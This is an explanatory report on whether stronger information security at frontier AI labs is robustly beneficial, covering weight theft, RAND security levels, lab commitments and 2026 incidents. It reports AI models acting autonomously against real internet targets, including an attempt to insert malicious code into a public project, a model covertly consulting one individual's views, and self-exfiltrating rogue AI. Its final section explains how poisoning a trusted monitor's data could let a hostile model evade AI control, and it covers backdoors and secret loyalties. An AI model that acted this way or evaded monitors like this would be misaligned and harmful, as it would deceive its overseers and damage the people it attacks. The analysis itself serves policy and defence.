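# Is stronger information security at frontier AI labs robustly beneficial?

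## What would be protected, and what would "robustly beneficial" mean?

Information security at frontier AI labs means stopping outsiders and disloyal insiders from stealing or tampering with the most capable AI systems and the knowledge behind them. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. They have always had a commercial reason to guard their work. The worry that a stolen model could help someone mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons has added a public interest reason, and people who disagree on most other questions about AI now tend to agree that the labs should improve their security. *Hot Take*, a short forum post by Jordan, calls this the consensus view and then explains why he doubts it.

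Whether the consensus holds up depends a good deal on what "security" covers, because the word can refer to guarding quite different things.

### Weights, insights and facts

A language model is stored as a very long list of numbers. Training starts with more or less random numbers, runs vast amounts of text through the model, and adjusts the numbers slightly after each batch so that the model predicts text better. The final numbers are the model weights. They form one very large file, which engineers may split into pieces but which can be copied like any other file. For a frontier model, the file takes up terabytes, roughly the capacity of a laptop's whole drive or more.

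Everything expensive about making the model has already gone into that file. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gave the reported training costs of two models of the time in *Securing AI Model Weights*: $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who copies the weights pays none of that, and also skips gathering the data and working out the methods. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND then priced at under half a cent for about 750 words. The thief also needs the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculation into which the numbers fit, and may be able to infer it from the weights. Safeguards do not survive the theft either. As Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, pointed out, whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training, and the lab no longer controls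 who uses the model or for what. (None of this applies to a model whose weights the developer has published. There is nothing left to steal.)

Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that make AI models better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), uses the term for everything from the design of a model to tricks for running it faster. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences. Short insights can still be valuable. The central idea of the transformer, the design on which modern language models are based, is compact enough that experts at a RAND workshop thought an insight like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. People who know such an insight carry it out of the building in their heads every evening,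 which nobody could do with terabytes of model weights. Copies of it are also stored in documents, in chat messages and on laptops.

Stolen weights and stolen algorithmic insights also differ in value. Weights can be used immediately, but they give the thief only one model, which becomes outdated, while an insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of tuning a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who obtained the technique before publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made each of its own models more useful from then on. Only a rival with the computers, data and engineers to use an insight would benefit from it. The benefit could be large, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model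 performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

A lab can also protect facts about its capabilities: what models it has, what they can do and how it uses them. Suppose a lab has a model that can do most of the work its researchers do. Knowing this wouldn't let an outsider run or build the model, but it might change how a regulator, a rival government or the lab's neighbours act. Withholding such facts from outsiders is capability secrecy. It is often called security, although it doesn't by itself stop anyone copying a file.

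### Leaking and tampering

The standard definition of information security covers more than preventing leaks and theft, the only concern discussed so far. NIST's *information security* entry, in the glossary of the US standards institute, lists confidentiality (only authorised people get access), integrity (nobody improperly alters or destroys the information) and availability (the system works when people need it). Labs lose revenue whenever their service goes down, so they already have most of the incentive they need to maintain availability.

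*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off, or in a more advanced form a "secret loyalty" that needs no trigger. The paper considers secret loyalties beyond the models of its time but possible in the near future. For backdoors, it cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant one in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, with no sign that larger models needed more. An attacker who puts such documents on public websites may not need to break into the lab.

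A lab can protect its model weights without protecting its training methods, and vice versa. Suppose a lab called Larkfield keeps its weights on a few isolated servers from which no employee can copy them. If one of its researchers describes the new training recipe to a friend over dinner at a conference, the recipe has leaked even though the weights are secure. Suppose instead that Larkfield divides the recipe among several teams so that hardly anyone knows all of it, but an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a badly configured server. A thief who takes that copy gets the model but, at least at first, little of the method.

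In both stories, Larkfield can choose how much to disclose about its capabilities. It could secure the weights and recipe and still publish its test results, report accidents and let government evaluators try the model. Or it could tell the public nothing while a foreign intelligence service that has copied the weights knows what the model can do.

Tampering is also separate from leaks. If an attacker plants poisoned examples in public code collections and Larkfield's next model learns from them to write subtly insecure software, the model's integrity is compromised even though nothing has leaked. If Larkfield instead publishes its weights online with a digital fingerprint that lets anyone check their copy, the weights are no longer confidential, but their integrity is intact.

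The separation has limits. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to make them, and that outsiders can guess some insights from a product's behaviour. Once the public could see models that reason at length before answering, rivals knew the concept too. So openness about what a model can do may also reveal a little about how the lab did it.

### RAND's five levels

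Most discussion of how much security a lab has, or should have, uses the scale from RAND's 2024 report. The scale runs from security level 1 (SL1) to SL5, and each level is defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
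| SL3 | Crime syndicates; the lab's own employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far less money and real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A hundred specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand experts, several years, up to $1 billion, plus infrastructure built over decades |

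The most capable countries can run more than a hundred operations of the SL4 kind a year, but only a handful of the SL5 kind. So "safe against China" or "safe against the United States" could mean SL4 or SL5, depending on how badly the state wants the model. RAND also words its claims more cautiously at the higher levels. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them. Thiergart personally estimated in 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.

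The 2026 report adds a parallel scale for insights, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same five classes of attacker. It renames the older levels WSL1 to WSL5 to show that they apply to weights. A lab can aim for different levels on the two scales. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical lab that protects its weights at WSL4 and its insights at ISL2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Protecting insights at a higher level than weights makes less sense, since protecting insights starts with adequately protecting the models that embody them.

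Neither report recommends a level. RAND's researchers describe what it would take to stop a given attacker but leave open whether doing so is worthwhile, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explicitly decline to say which insights labs should share and which they should secure. Both scales cover theft but not tampering, and Banerjee and Aarne found no comparable framework for integrity. The levels also don't measure how much a lab tells the public, so a lab could reach SL5 and still be completely candid about its models.

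### What "robustly beneficial" demands

A policy is robustly beneficial if it is good on balance under every serious view of the disputed questions, and not only under one's own. To put it more exactly, let V(a, w) stand for how well things go if the labs take course a and view w turns out to be right. Then raising security is robustly beneficial when

V(raise, w) > V(leave as is, w) for every serious view w.

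This standard is stricter than positive expected value. Suppose raising security is worth 10 points if the first of three views is true, 1 point if the second is, and −2 if the third is. Someone who thinks the three equally likely should expect a gain of 3 and go ahead. The policy still isn't robust, because someone who is sure of the third view has good reason to oppose it. Because the benefit only has to hold "on balance", a view on which security has major drawbacks is not a counterexample if the benefits outweigh them on that view. "Serious" has to exclude some views, since a sufficiently strange theory can make any policy look bad, but it should include any position that informed people hold and can argue for.

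Decision theorists use the word in a related but looser sense. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines advice for cases of "deep uncertainty", where nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on the possible futures. The advice is to choose an option that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. In one study the paper describes, Robalino and Lempert compared carbon taxes alone, technology subsidies alone and a mixture of the two across 1,611 combinations of assumptions about the economy and the climate. They scored each policy by its regret, the gap between its result and that of the best policy in the same scenario. The last step of the method is to look for scenarios in which the recommended policy does badly. The definition above is stricter because it requires a gain on every view, but laxer because it compares more security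 only with leaving things as they are. A measure could therefore meet the definition and still be a worse choice than another use of the same money and effort.

*Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) distinguishes two ways a policy can fail to be robustly beneficial. Outcome robustness concerns whether the policy's goal, here less theft from AI labs, would be good at all. Implementation robustness concerns whether the measure really reduces theft without interfering with other important things. For example, compartmentalisation, which limits each employee to the information their job requires, might cut theft sharply but also keep employees from noticing that their company is doing something dangerous. Someone could therefore welcome less theft but reject compartmentalisation.

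The answer also depends on how much security is meant. "Some more security is good" means that the next step up from where labs stand today is an improvement. "More is always good" means that every step is. "The highest level is good" means that a lab at SL5 is better than the same lab today, whatever happens in between. The second claim implies the other two, but neither the first nor the third implies any of the others. The early steps could be easy and useful and the last ones disastrous, or half-measures could bring most of the drawbacks while only the full set keeps states out. Jordan's post argues from the two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, hardly anyone would pay to train one. If theft were impossible, the first to build a very powerful system could dominate everyone else, so everyone would race to build it. He infers that a small step towards more security makes racing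 a little more attractive. That may be so, but the extremes alone don't show what a small step does. He also noticed that his reasoning predicted little investment at existing levels of security, when OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, and he granted that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about misuse.

Which views must the claim survive? Three disagreements matter most.

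- **Alignment**, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, may be fairly easy or very hard. If it is hard, the lab's own model is a danger even when nobody steals it.
- **Timelines**, the time left before AI can do nearly everything people can, may be short or long.
- **Trust** in the leading companies and in the government over them may be high or low. For someone who distrusts them, keeping a powerful model in their hands alone is hardly a comfort.

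These answers can be combined in any way, which gives eight positions, not counting uncertainty. The positions are far apart. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), three forecasters from the first camp gave median dates between 2030 and 2035 for AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, from the second, expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another fifty years. In what is the best-known attempt at agreement across these views, the two camps still listed policies they considered sensible in any possible future. They favored less secrecy about capabilities. Their list includes transparency about capabilities and safety incidents, and a warning that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, but it does not include protection against theft.

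This report tests the claim that stronger security at frontier labs limits proliferation, the spread of dangerous capabilities to more actors, and that this is good on all eight positions. Some critics reply that theft adds little when rivals can imitate a model or soon catch up by themselves. Others argue, as *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* does, that a lead nobody can steal makes winning more valuable and losing worse, which gives states more reason to race. Others object that secrecy keeps information from auditors and regulators, makes international agreements harder to verify, concentrates power in a few companies, draws the state into running them and closes off research. And some doubt that labs can keep capable states out at all, or can do so without slowing research too much to be worthwhile. Brundage half-jokingly calls this last group "security doomers"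 in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, though he thinks that weights, at least, are worth protecting.

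## How well are the labs protected now, and can they be made safe against states?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic can reliably keep a capable state away from its model weights today. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that both companies were at or just below SL3, the level at which a lab should withstand crime syndicates and its own employees. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it, according to the Reuters summary in The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, who once worked on the US National Security Council and has examined both labs' security, as saying that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

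Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. That is a fair complaint about precision, since an outsider can miss protections that a lab has no reason to advertise, as well as holes. But it makes little difference to the question of states, because Anthropic has itself conceded that its protections fall short there. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) goes through the company's 186-page report on the dangers of its models. In that report, Anthropic described its protections for weights as a defence against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded sophisticated insiders and states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the higher bar of defending against those attackers.

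Thiergart placed most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3 in 2025. If she and the Financial Times's sources are both about right, the labs have improved by less than one level since then.

### Promises and exceptions

Nearly all the large developers have promised to protect their weights. In 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, found commitments to weight security in 11 company policies. Anthropic's promises are the easiest to check against their exceptions because it logs each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to what its models can do.

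On that log, Anthropic (2026) includes an October 2024 list of security measures it planned for its more dangerous models. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and only after giving a reason, using a hardware key and getting a colleague's approval. Anthropic also planned to plant fake weights to bait intruders and to sweep its offices for listening devices. It called these descriptions non-binding.

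In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed ASL-3, the security standard its measures were to meet. Until then, ASL-3 had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees working for a foreign government. A new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, whoever they worked for. RAND's SL3, a separate security level with a similar name, includes attacks by employees, so the amended ASL-3 arguably requires less on this point. Critics pointed out that Anthropic's models run on computers belonging to other companies, such as Amazon and Google. If staff there count as sophisticated insiders, the exclusion could cover hundreds of people with a real opportunity to reach the model weights.

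Anthropic's reason for leaving states out, according to its 2025 policy, was that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase a state's ability to do harm. If so, theft by a state would be a commercial loss but not much of a public danger. But this reasoning applies only to models too weak to give a state much help. By 2026 Anthropic was holding Mythos 5 back from general release because its tests showed a large increase in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, which states want.

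Anthropic then completely rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version moved many security aims into a public list of goals, including research projects to reach unprecedented levels of security. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from an AI governance research centre, notes that Anthropic called the goals "no hard commitments", while accepting that missing them would reflect badly on the company. Anthropic had launched the research projects by April. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the rewrite, explains that Anthropic loosened the wording because it thought it might be unable to meet its higher levels alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible" without help from the national security community.

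The August report lists ten protections now in place, including limits on how much data can leave the servers, a requirement that two people approve access to weights, and a ban on unapproved software. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten and did not indicate which six. The redaction is defensible because publishing the weak points would help attackers, but it leaves the public unable to tell which protections work properly.

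Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the labs' spending on security doesn't match the danger they describe. She says they "could do a lot more" and that someone should require them to (Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). The labs have at least begun hiring people to work on the problem. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA.

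### What intruders have taken so far

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed theft of frontier model weights as of December 2025. None of the break-ins that became public during 2026 has been confirmed as a weight theft either.

In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists this among several lapses at frontier companies. The leaked information was closer to algorithmic insights than to weights. In September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of one of Anthropic's Claude models, as CBS News recounts in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, explains that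 they were taking part in a bug-hunting programme, in which outsiders look for flaws so that the company can repair them. The break-in was not a theft, but it shows that a handful of people could find a way in.

Anthropic's best-documented loss of control over model access in 2026 involved Mythos Preview, then among its most capable models. A few contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an API key, a password that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that the route stayed open for several weeks and, for about two of them, gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning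 about it. Nobody took weights or customer data.

The contractors never had the model, though press accounts easily confuse such a case with theft. The contractors could only send questions to the model on computers that Anthropic controlled, and they lost access when Anthropic cancelled the key. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without a key, and the lab cannot take it back. Anthropic's (2026) proposed framework for regulating advanced AI counts copying weights out without authorisation as a "critical safety incident", whether or not harm follows.

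Unauthorised use can still do damage. Someone might get one dangerous answer, or collect enough answers to train another model. The lab can usually review what happened afterwards, but even that can fail. For eleven months up to April 2026, Anthropic had its biological filters switched off by mistake for all traffic from its human-feedback contractors, about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the filters would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found nothing worrying, but it was reconstructing events it should have seen at the time.

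The contractor case also bears on how much comfort to take from the absence of confirmed thefts. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. A copied file is still where it was, so a careful thief leaves nothing missing, and a state that has a rival's weights has every reason to keep quiet. Let p be the chance that someone has stolen frontier weights, as judged before looking at the news, and d the chance that such a theft would have come to light by now. After hearing of none, the chance should fall to

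p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

This example uses a 30% prior chance of theft (p), purely for illustration. If thefts come to light 90% of the time, the absence of a confirmed theft lowers that chance to about 4%. If they come to light only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26%. The absence of a confirmed theft is therefore good evidence against theft by clumsy thieves, but weak evidence against theft by the intelligence services that the labs put out of scope.

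### AI on the attacker's side

RAND defined its security levels by the attacker's people, time and money. That made sense while a given budget bought a fairly stable amount of skill, but AI is changing how much skill it buys.

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated company network on which people or models can practise attacks. The institute had hardened this one and had not deliberately left a way in. Both OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research along the way. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never taken over this range, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until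 April.

The test doesn't show that $168 now buys an SL3 operation, on which RAND's attacker may spend thousands of times as much. Nobody was defending the simulated network, whereas a frontier lab has staff watching for intruders. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them more initial access than intended. Still, attackers can clearly do more for the same money than before, so a lab whose defences met SL3 last year can fall below it this year without changing anything.

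Models have also used these abilities outside simulations. The August risk report covers July tests in which the institute gave several models access to the live internet and removed their normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, the models acted on their own against real targets. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, the most serious of which was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

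Human attackers are using AI too. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. They used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. Such safeguards give attackers one reason to steal a model's weights, since they can remove the safeguards from a stolen copy. In early December, US officials told the New York Times that hackers tied to China were suspected of using Artex, an AI tool that automates attacks, to get into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. China has historically denied such accusations. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) quotes an Atlantic Council fellow as saying that China's hackers are "often some of the first" to take up new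 tools.

The Hacktron episode suggests that defenders gain from the same models, since OpenAI learned of a hole it could then close. Anthropic nevertheless expects protecting weights to become harder, for three reasons it gave in its August report. First, the labs keep adding computers from suppliers whose security is uneven. Second, models improve faster than defences do. Third, as a lab checks its customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy a model through its answers, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

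### Could a lab keep out a top state?

Brundage's case for protecting weights is that the file is very large and few people need to handle it directly. Hundreds of researchers at the imaginary lab Larkfield can use its model all day by sending it questions, without being able to copy it. A large file also takes time to move. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the servers holding them can send out at most 1 megabyte per second, copying the file would take 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, during which somebody might notice. A lab can only lower that limit so far, because the servers also have to send answers to customers.

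Sceptics think that no file in daily use can be kept from a top state. A model's weights must be loaded onto computers before it can answer questions, and a popular model needs a great many computers, often in buildings the lab doesn't own. Each machine, supplier and administrator is a possible way in, and a state can try all of them, including by bribing or threatening people. The sceptics also point out that states regularly steal secrets from one another. If the reports about Artex are right, even the CIA and the FBI could not keep sensitive networks secure. The comparison is imperfect, because many people need to read and write documents on an intelligence agency's networks, while hardly anyone needs to read a weights file. But it does suggest that copying ordinary government practice would not make a lab safe.

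The experts RAND consulted also disagree with one another. In its 2024 report, RAND listed urgent measures that it considered mostly feasible, but stressed how hard it is to avoid leaving a serious gap somewhere. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, argues that the companies are behind but that the problem is solvable with a lot of work.

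Part of the dispute depends on which model is to be protected. A model that serves millions of customers has to run in many places, but one that a lab uses only for its own research could run on a few isolated servers. Some people who have given up on protecting the public model think this would be feasible. Others reply that the necessary buildings and equipment don't exist yet, and that putting them in place would stop a lab's frontier training for months or years.

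"Safe against states" is also too coarse a target, because even the most capable countries can mount only a handful of top-priority (SL5) operations a year. A lab that reached SL4 would still be vulnerable to such an operation, but the attacker would have to use one of that handful on it, and perhaps another when the next model came out. Moving from SL3 to SL4 therefore has some value even if the sceptics are right about SL5.

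The more serious obstacle is the burden on labs. Rosen told the Financial Times that stronger security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information, all of which could slow the development of models. The SL5 Standard of May 2026 is an attempt to turn RAND's top level into requirements that a lab could build to, and how long these take to meet matters as much as what they are. A lab can change who is allowed to log in within days, but replacing a data centre or its chips takes much longer, and at SL5 the lab would probably also need its government's help. A lab that waits until its models are plainly worth a state's best effort will therefore start too late. If timelines are short, it may already be too late for the slowest parts.

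None of this helps much with secrets that take up little data, so Brundage's argument, though a good one for weights, does not carry over to insights. In the same week as the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although it and other US agencies added that the risk was not immediate or widespread. A mathematical discovery of this kind, or the central idea of a new training method, may fit in a short document. A limit on outgoing data that delays the theft of terabytes by three weeks would let such a document through in a moment. The people who understand these ideas also have to talk to one another to do their work.

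## Why might security help whatever one believes about alignment?

The argument that guarding AI companies is a matter of public safety as well as business predates ChatGPT. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (Ladish and Heim, 2022) presented it to readers worried about human extinction. Jeffrey Ladish was then on Anthropic's security team, which consisted of two part-time people. He and Lennart Heim expected states to target any company close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly whatever people can. Intelligence agencies can read the same arguments about AGI as everyone else, and believing the technology will be decisive is reason enough to steal it. Keeping thieves out would make it harder for incautious groups to get an AGI. Ladish and Heim thought it would also ease the competitive pressure on the companies building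 one, nearly the opposite of what Jordan and other critics later argued about racing.

By February 2024, when Ladish gave the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people, but he was pessimistic. His reasons for wanting security had barely changed since 2022, but he had come to doubt that companies would reach SL5 without heavy government involvement. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, so any company that paid for it would fall behind those that didn't. He also expected that states had already stolen weights, though from models too weak for the theft to be a catastrophe.

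### The argument in five premises

Set out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Whoever steals a model's weights can run it without the owner's safeguards or monitoring, and with little to fear from the law.
2. Nobody can undo the theft.
3. The more people hold a dangerous model, the likelier it is that one of them misuses it or handles it carelessly.
4. Better security reduces the number of holders.
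5. It does so at an acceptable cost.

None of these involves alignment or timelines, which helps explain why people who agree on little else accept the conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), a collection of podcast interviews, the host Rob Wiblin guessed that most people would find strict security for frontier models good or at worst neutral. His guest Tantum Collins, a policy researcher, agreed.

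Ladish's research group spent a few hundred dollars to remove the safety training from Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. Someone with stolen weights could do the same, and would also escape the monitoring that can catch a customer asking for help with a weapon. A thief also has less to lose than the owner, since a company whose model helps with an attack may lose customers and face lawsuits, while a thief who can't be identified can't be sued.

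The irreversibility of theft matters because labs rely on fixing problems later. When users find a way around a model's safeguards, the lab can retrain the model or cut those users off, but it can't do either with a stolen copy on someone else's computers. Sella Nevo of RAND told 80,000 Hours that a stolen model becoming outdated may matter for competition between countries but is little comfort about abuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible still can after a better one appears. The model does keep its abilities, but they may become less useful as the world changes. For example, a stolen model helps a hacker less once software companies have fixed the flaws it can find.

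The claim about the number of holders is partly arithmetic. If each of n holders has the same independent chance q of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each holder's chance of causing a disaster, q, is 2%, the total risk is 2% with one holder, about 10% with five, and about 33% with twenty. Ladish argued that thieves are worse than the average holder, because a group willing to steal a model is probably under pressure and unlikely to be careful with it. If a lab with a 2% chance of causing a disaster loses its model to five thieves with a 10% chance each, the total risk rises to about 42%. These numbers are only illustrations, and they rest on the big assumption that the holders' risks are independent. Holders might deter one another or use their copies to defend themselves, in which case the risk would grow more slowly than the formula implies.

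Whether security reduces the number of holders depends on who the attacker is. Security has a poor record against states. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property in its F-35 fighter, but according to Ladish, China still got many of the plans by starting with less secure companies in the supply chain. Security can do more against weaker thieves. In 2022 Lapsus$, a group that Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers, got into the chip designer Nvidia by tricking people, without needing a previously unknown software flaw. Ladish and Heim thought that good security practice could have blunted the attack or made it much more expensive.

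Cost is the loosest part of the argument, since "acceptable" depends on how far a lab goes. Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that security trades off against productivity, up to the extreme where only one person can use the model. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, estimated that a lab could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. For SL5 they estimated at least five years, with active support from national security agencies. (Several of the paper's authors work for firms that sell AI security services, as it discloses.)

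Later sections cover objections to different premises of this argument. Hardly anyone disputes that stolen weights escape the owner's safeguards, or that theft is irreversible. People who think that rivals will copy a model or catch up anyway, or that states will always get in, deny that security does much to reduce the number of holders. People who fear concentrated power question whether more holders means more danger, since a sole holder may be dangerous because nobody can resist it. People who object on grounds of racing, safety research, outside oversight, state control or international verification argue that security has greater downsides than it seems to.

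The argument also applies to only part of what "security" covers. It applies best to model weights. It applies less directly to algorithmic insights, because someone who steals an insight still has to build a model with it, though that model will never have had the owner's safeguards. It doesn't support keeping a model's capabilities secret, because publishing a test result doesn't give anyone a model to run.

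### What each view gains

multipliercg, in *Securing AI from exfiltration*, names four disasters that protecting weights and algorithms should help prevent: a terrorist builds a bioweapon with a stolen model, a careless thief creates a superintelligence and loses control of it, a state uses a stolen model to establish lasting totalitarian rule, or a rogue AI copies itself out. People who disagree about which of these is likely can still want the same locks, but they don't all gain equally from them.

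If alignment turns out to be easy and labs can build models that reliably refuse to help with weapons, most of the remaining danger will come from people, especially anyone with a copy that no longer refuses. The better a lab's own alignment works, the larger the share of the danger that comes from theft, so people who expect alignment to be easy have the most straightforward reason to want security.

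Someone who thinks alignment is hard will want the option to stop. If tests suggest that a lab's new model is deceiving the staff, the lab can shut it down and secure the weights, but a rival that has stolen a copy can keep using it. The rival may never see the test results, and if it stole the model because it was behind, it is unlikely to stop voluntarily. Theft also disrupts plans to have AI systems of roughly human ability do alignment research. As Ladish pointed out, such systems could equally do research that makes AI more capable, and a thief in a hurry might prefer that.

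Security helps less if one is thoroughly pessimistic about alignment. If Larkfield's own model will probably kill everyone, theft hardly adds to the danger, and security is useful only to the extent that Larkfield or its government might really stop. Wiblin raised a related worry with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, that security might be a false comfort and the honest message might be that nobody should train a model they can't protect. Karnofsky answered that refusing to train isn't much of a plan unless everyone in the world agrees to it permanently, and that a company full of security experts telling it "this thing is not safe" would feel less comfortable than companies do now. That is a fair answer if managers listen to their experts, but a large security team could also persuade a board that it is safe to go ahead.

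Someone who fears a takeover by insiders worries less about theft than about the people who already have the model. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. An executive might have staff train a secret loyalty into a model that later advises ministers or writes software for the army. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, warns that developers can already train simple secret loyalties into models with published weights, and that auditors who can only question the model miss them. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

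Many of the remedies are ordinary security measures. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a forum post on the same threat, recommends tamper-proof logs and a rule that several people must authorise any critical update, and notes that most of its proposals overlap with those for protecting weights. These measures help against insiders only if they also bind the people at the top. A lab that keeps every outsider away from the weights but lets its chief executive skip the approvals has, if anything, made a takeover easier. For people who distrust a lab, theft of the weights would help only if the new holder would restrain the lab, since the lab would still have its model.

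For some people, national advantage is reason enough to want stronger security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in Situational Awareness, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner complains that labs which expect to build the most powerful weapon America has ever had compare their security with that of "random tech startups". On this view the loss is the work itself, and Gekker and colleagues warn that a single compromised insider could steal years of research in minutes. But this reason doesn't appeal to everyone. An official in Beijing who wants China to lead gains no national advantage from better security at OpenAI, and may well prefer worse security there. He would share only the other reasons, such as not wanting a terrorist group to have the model.

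Commercial advantage justifies less security than the other reasons do. A company has good reason to keep its models from competitors, but each further layer of protection costs more, and much of the benefit goes to the public. Gekker and colleagues expect companies to stop short of SL5 for this reason. So all these people can want more security than the labs have now and still disagree about how much more.

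### Corrupting a model without stealing it

An attacker who wants a disaster may be able to cause one by corrupting a model inside the lab, without stealing its weights. This may also be easier than theft, because a lab can restrict outgoing data far more tightly than incoming data. Training requires enormous amounts of outside text and code, so a network that stops terabytes from leaving may still let in a few hundred poisoned documents.

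If Larkfield doesn't trust its model, it may use a weaker but more trusted model to check the stronger one's outputs and flag problems, an approach called AI control. An attacker could plant a backdoor in the weaker model by slipping examples into the data that Larkfield uses to tune it. The stronger model, if it really is hostile, would then cause harm without being flagged. If Larkfield does trust its model, it will probably keep fewer checks on it, and an attacker would only have to undo the alignment of one running copy. A lab with a well-aligned model therefore still needs security, and could even be easier to sabotage.

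Parts of such an attack already exist. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code collections that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used to train its R1 model. The text gave users a way round the model's safeguards. They also cite an experiment called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even though the researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced.

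Completing the whole chain is harder than completing any one part. An outsider who scatters poisoned text can't control which pieces survive the lab's filters or how they affect the model. The data for tuning a monitor is mostly kept inside the lab, so an attacker would probably need an insider or a break-in to reach it. States also have more use for a working copy of a model than for sabotaging the original. Banerjee and Aarne thought attacks that only degrade a model were unlikely at the capability levels they were writing about, but expected that to change if AI became central to weapons. They still ranked states as the most likely to attack a model's integrity.

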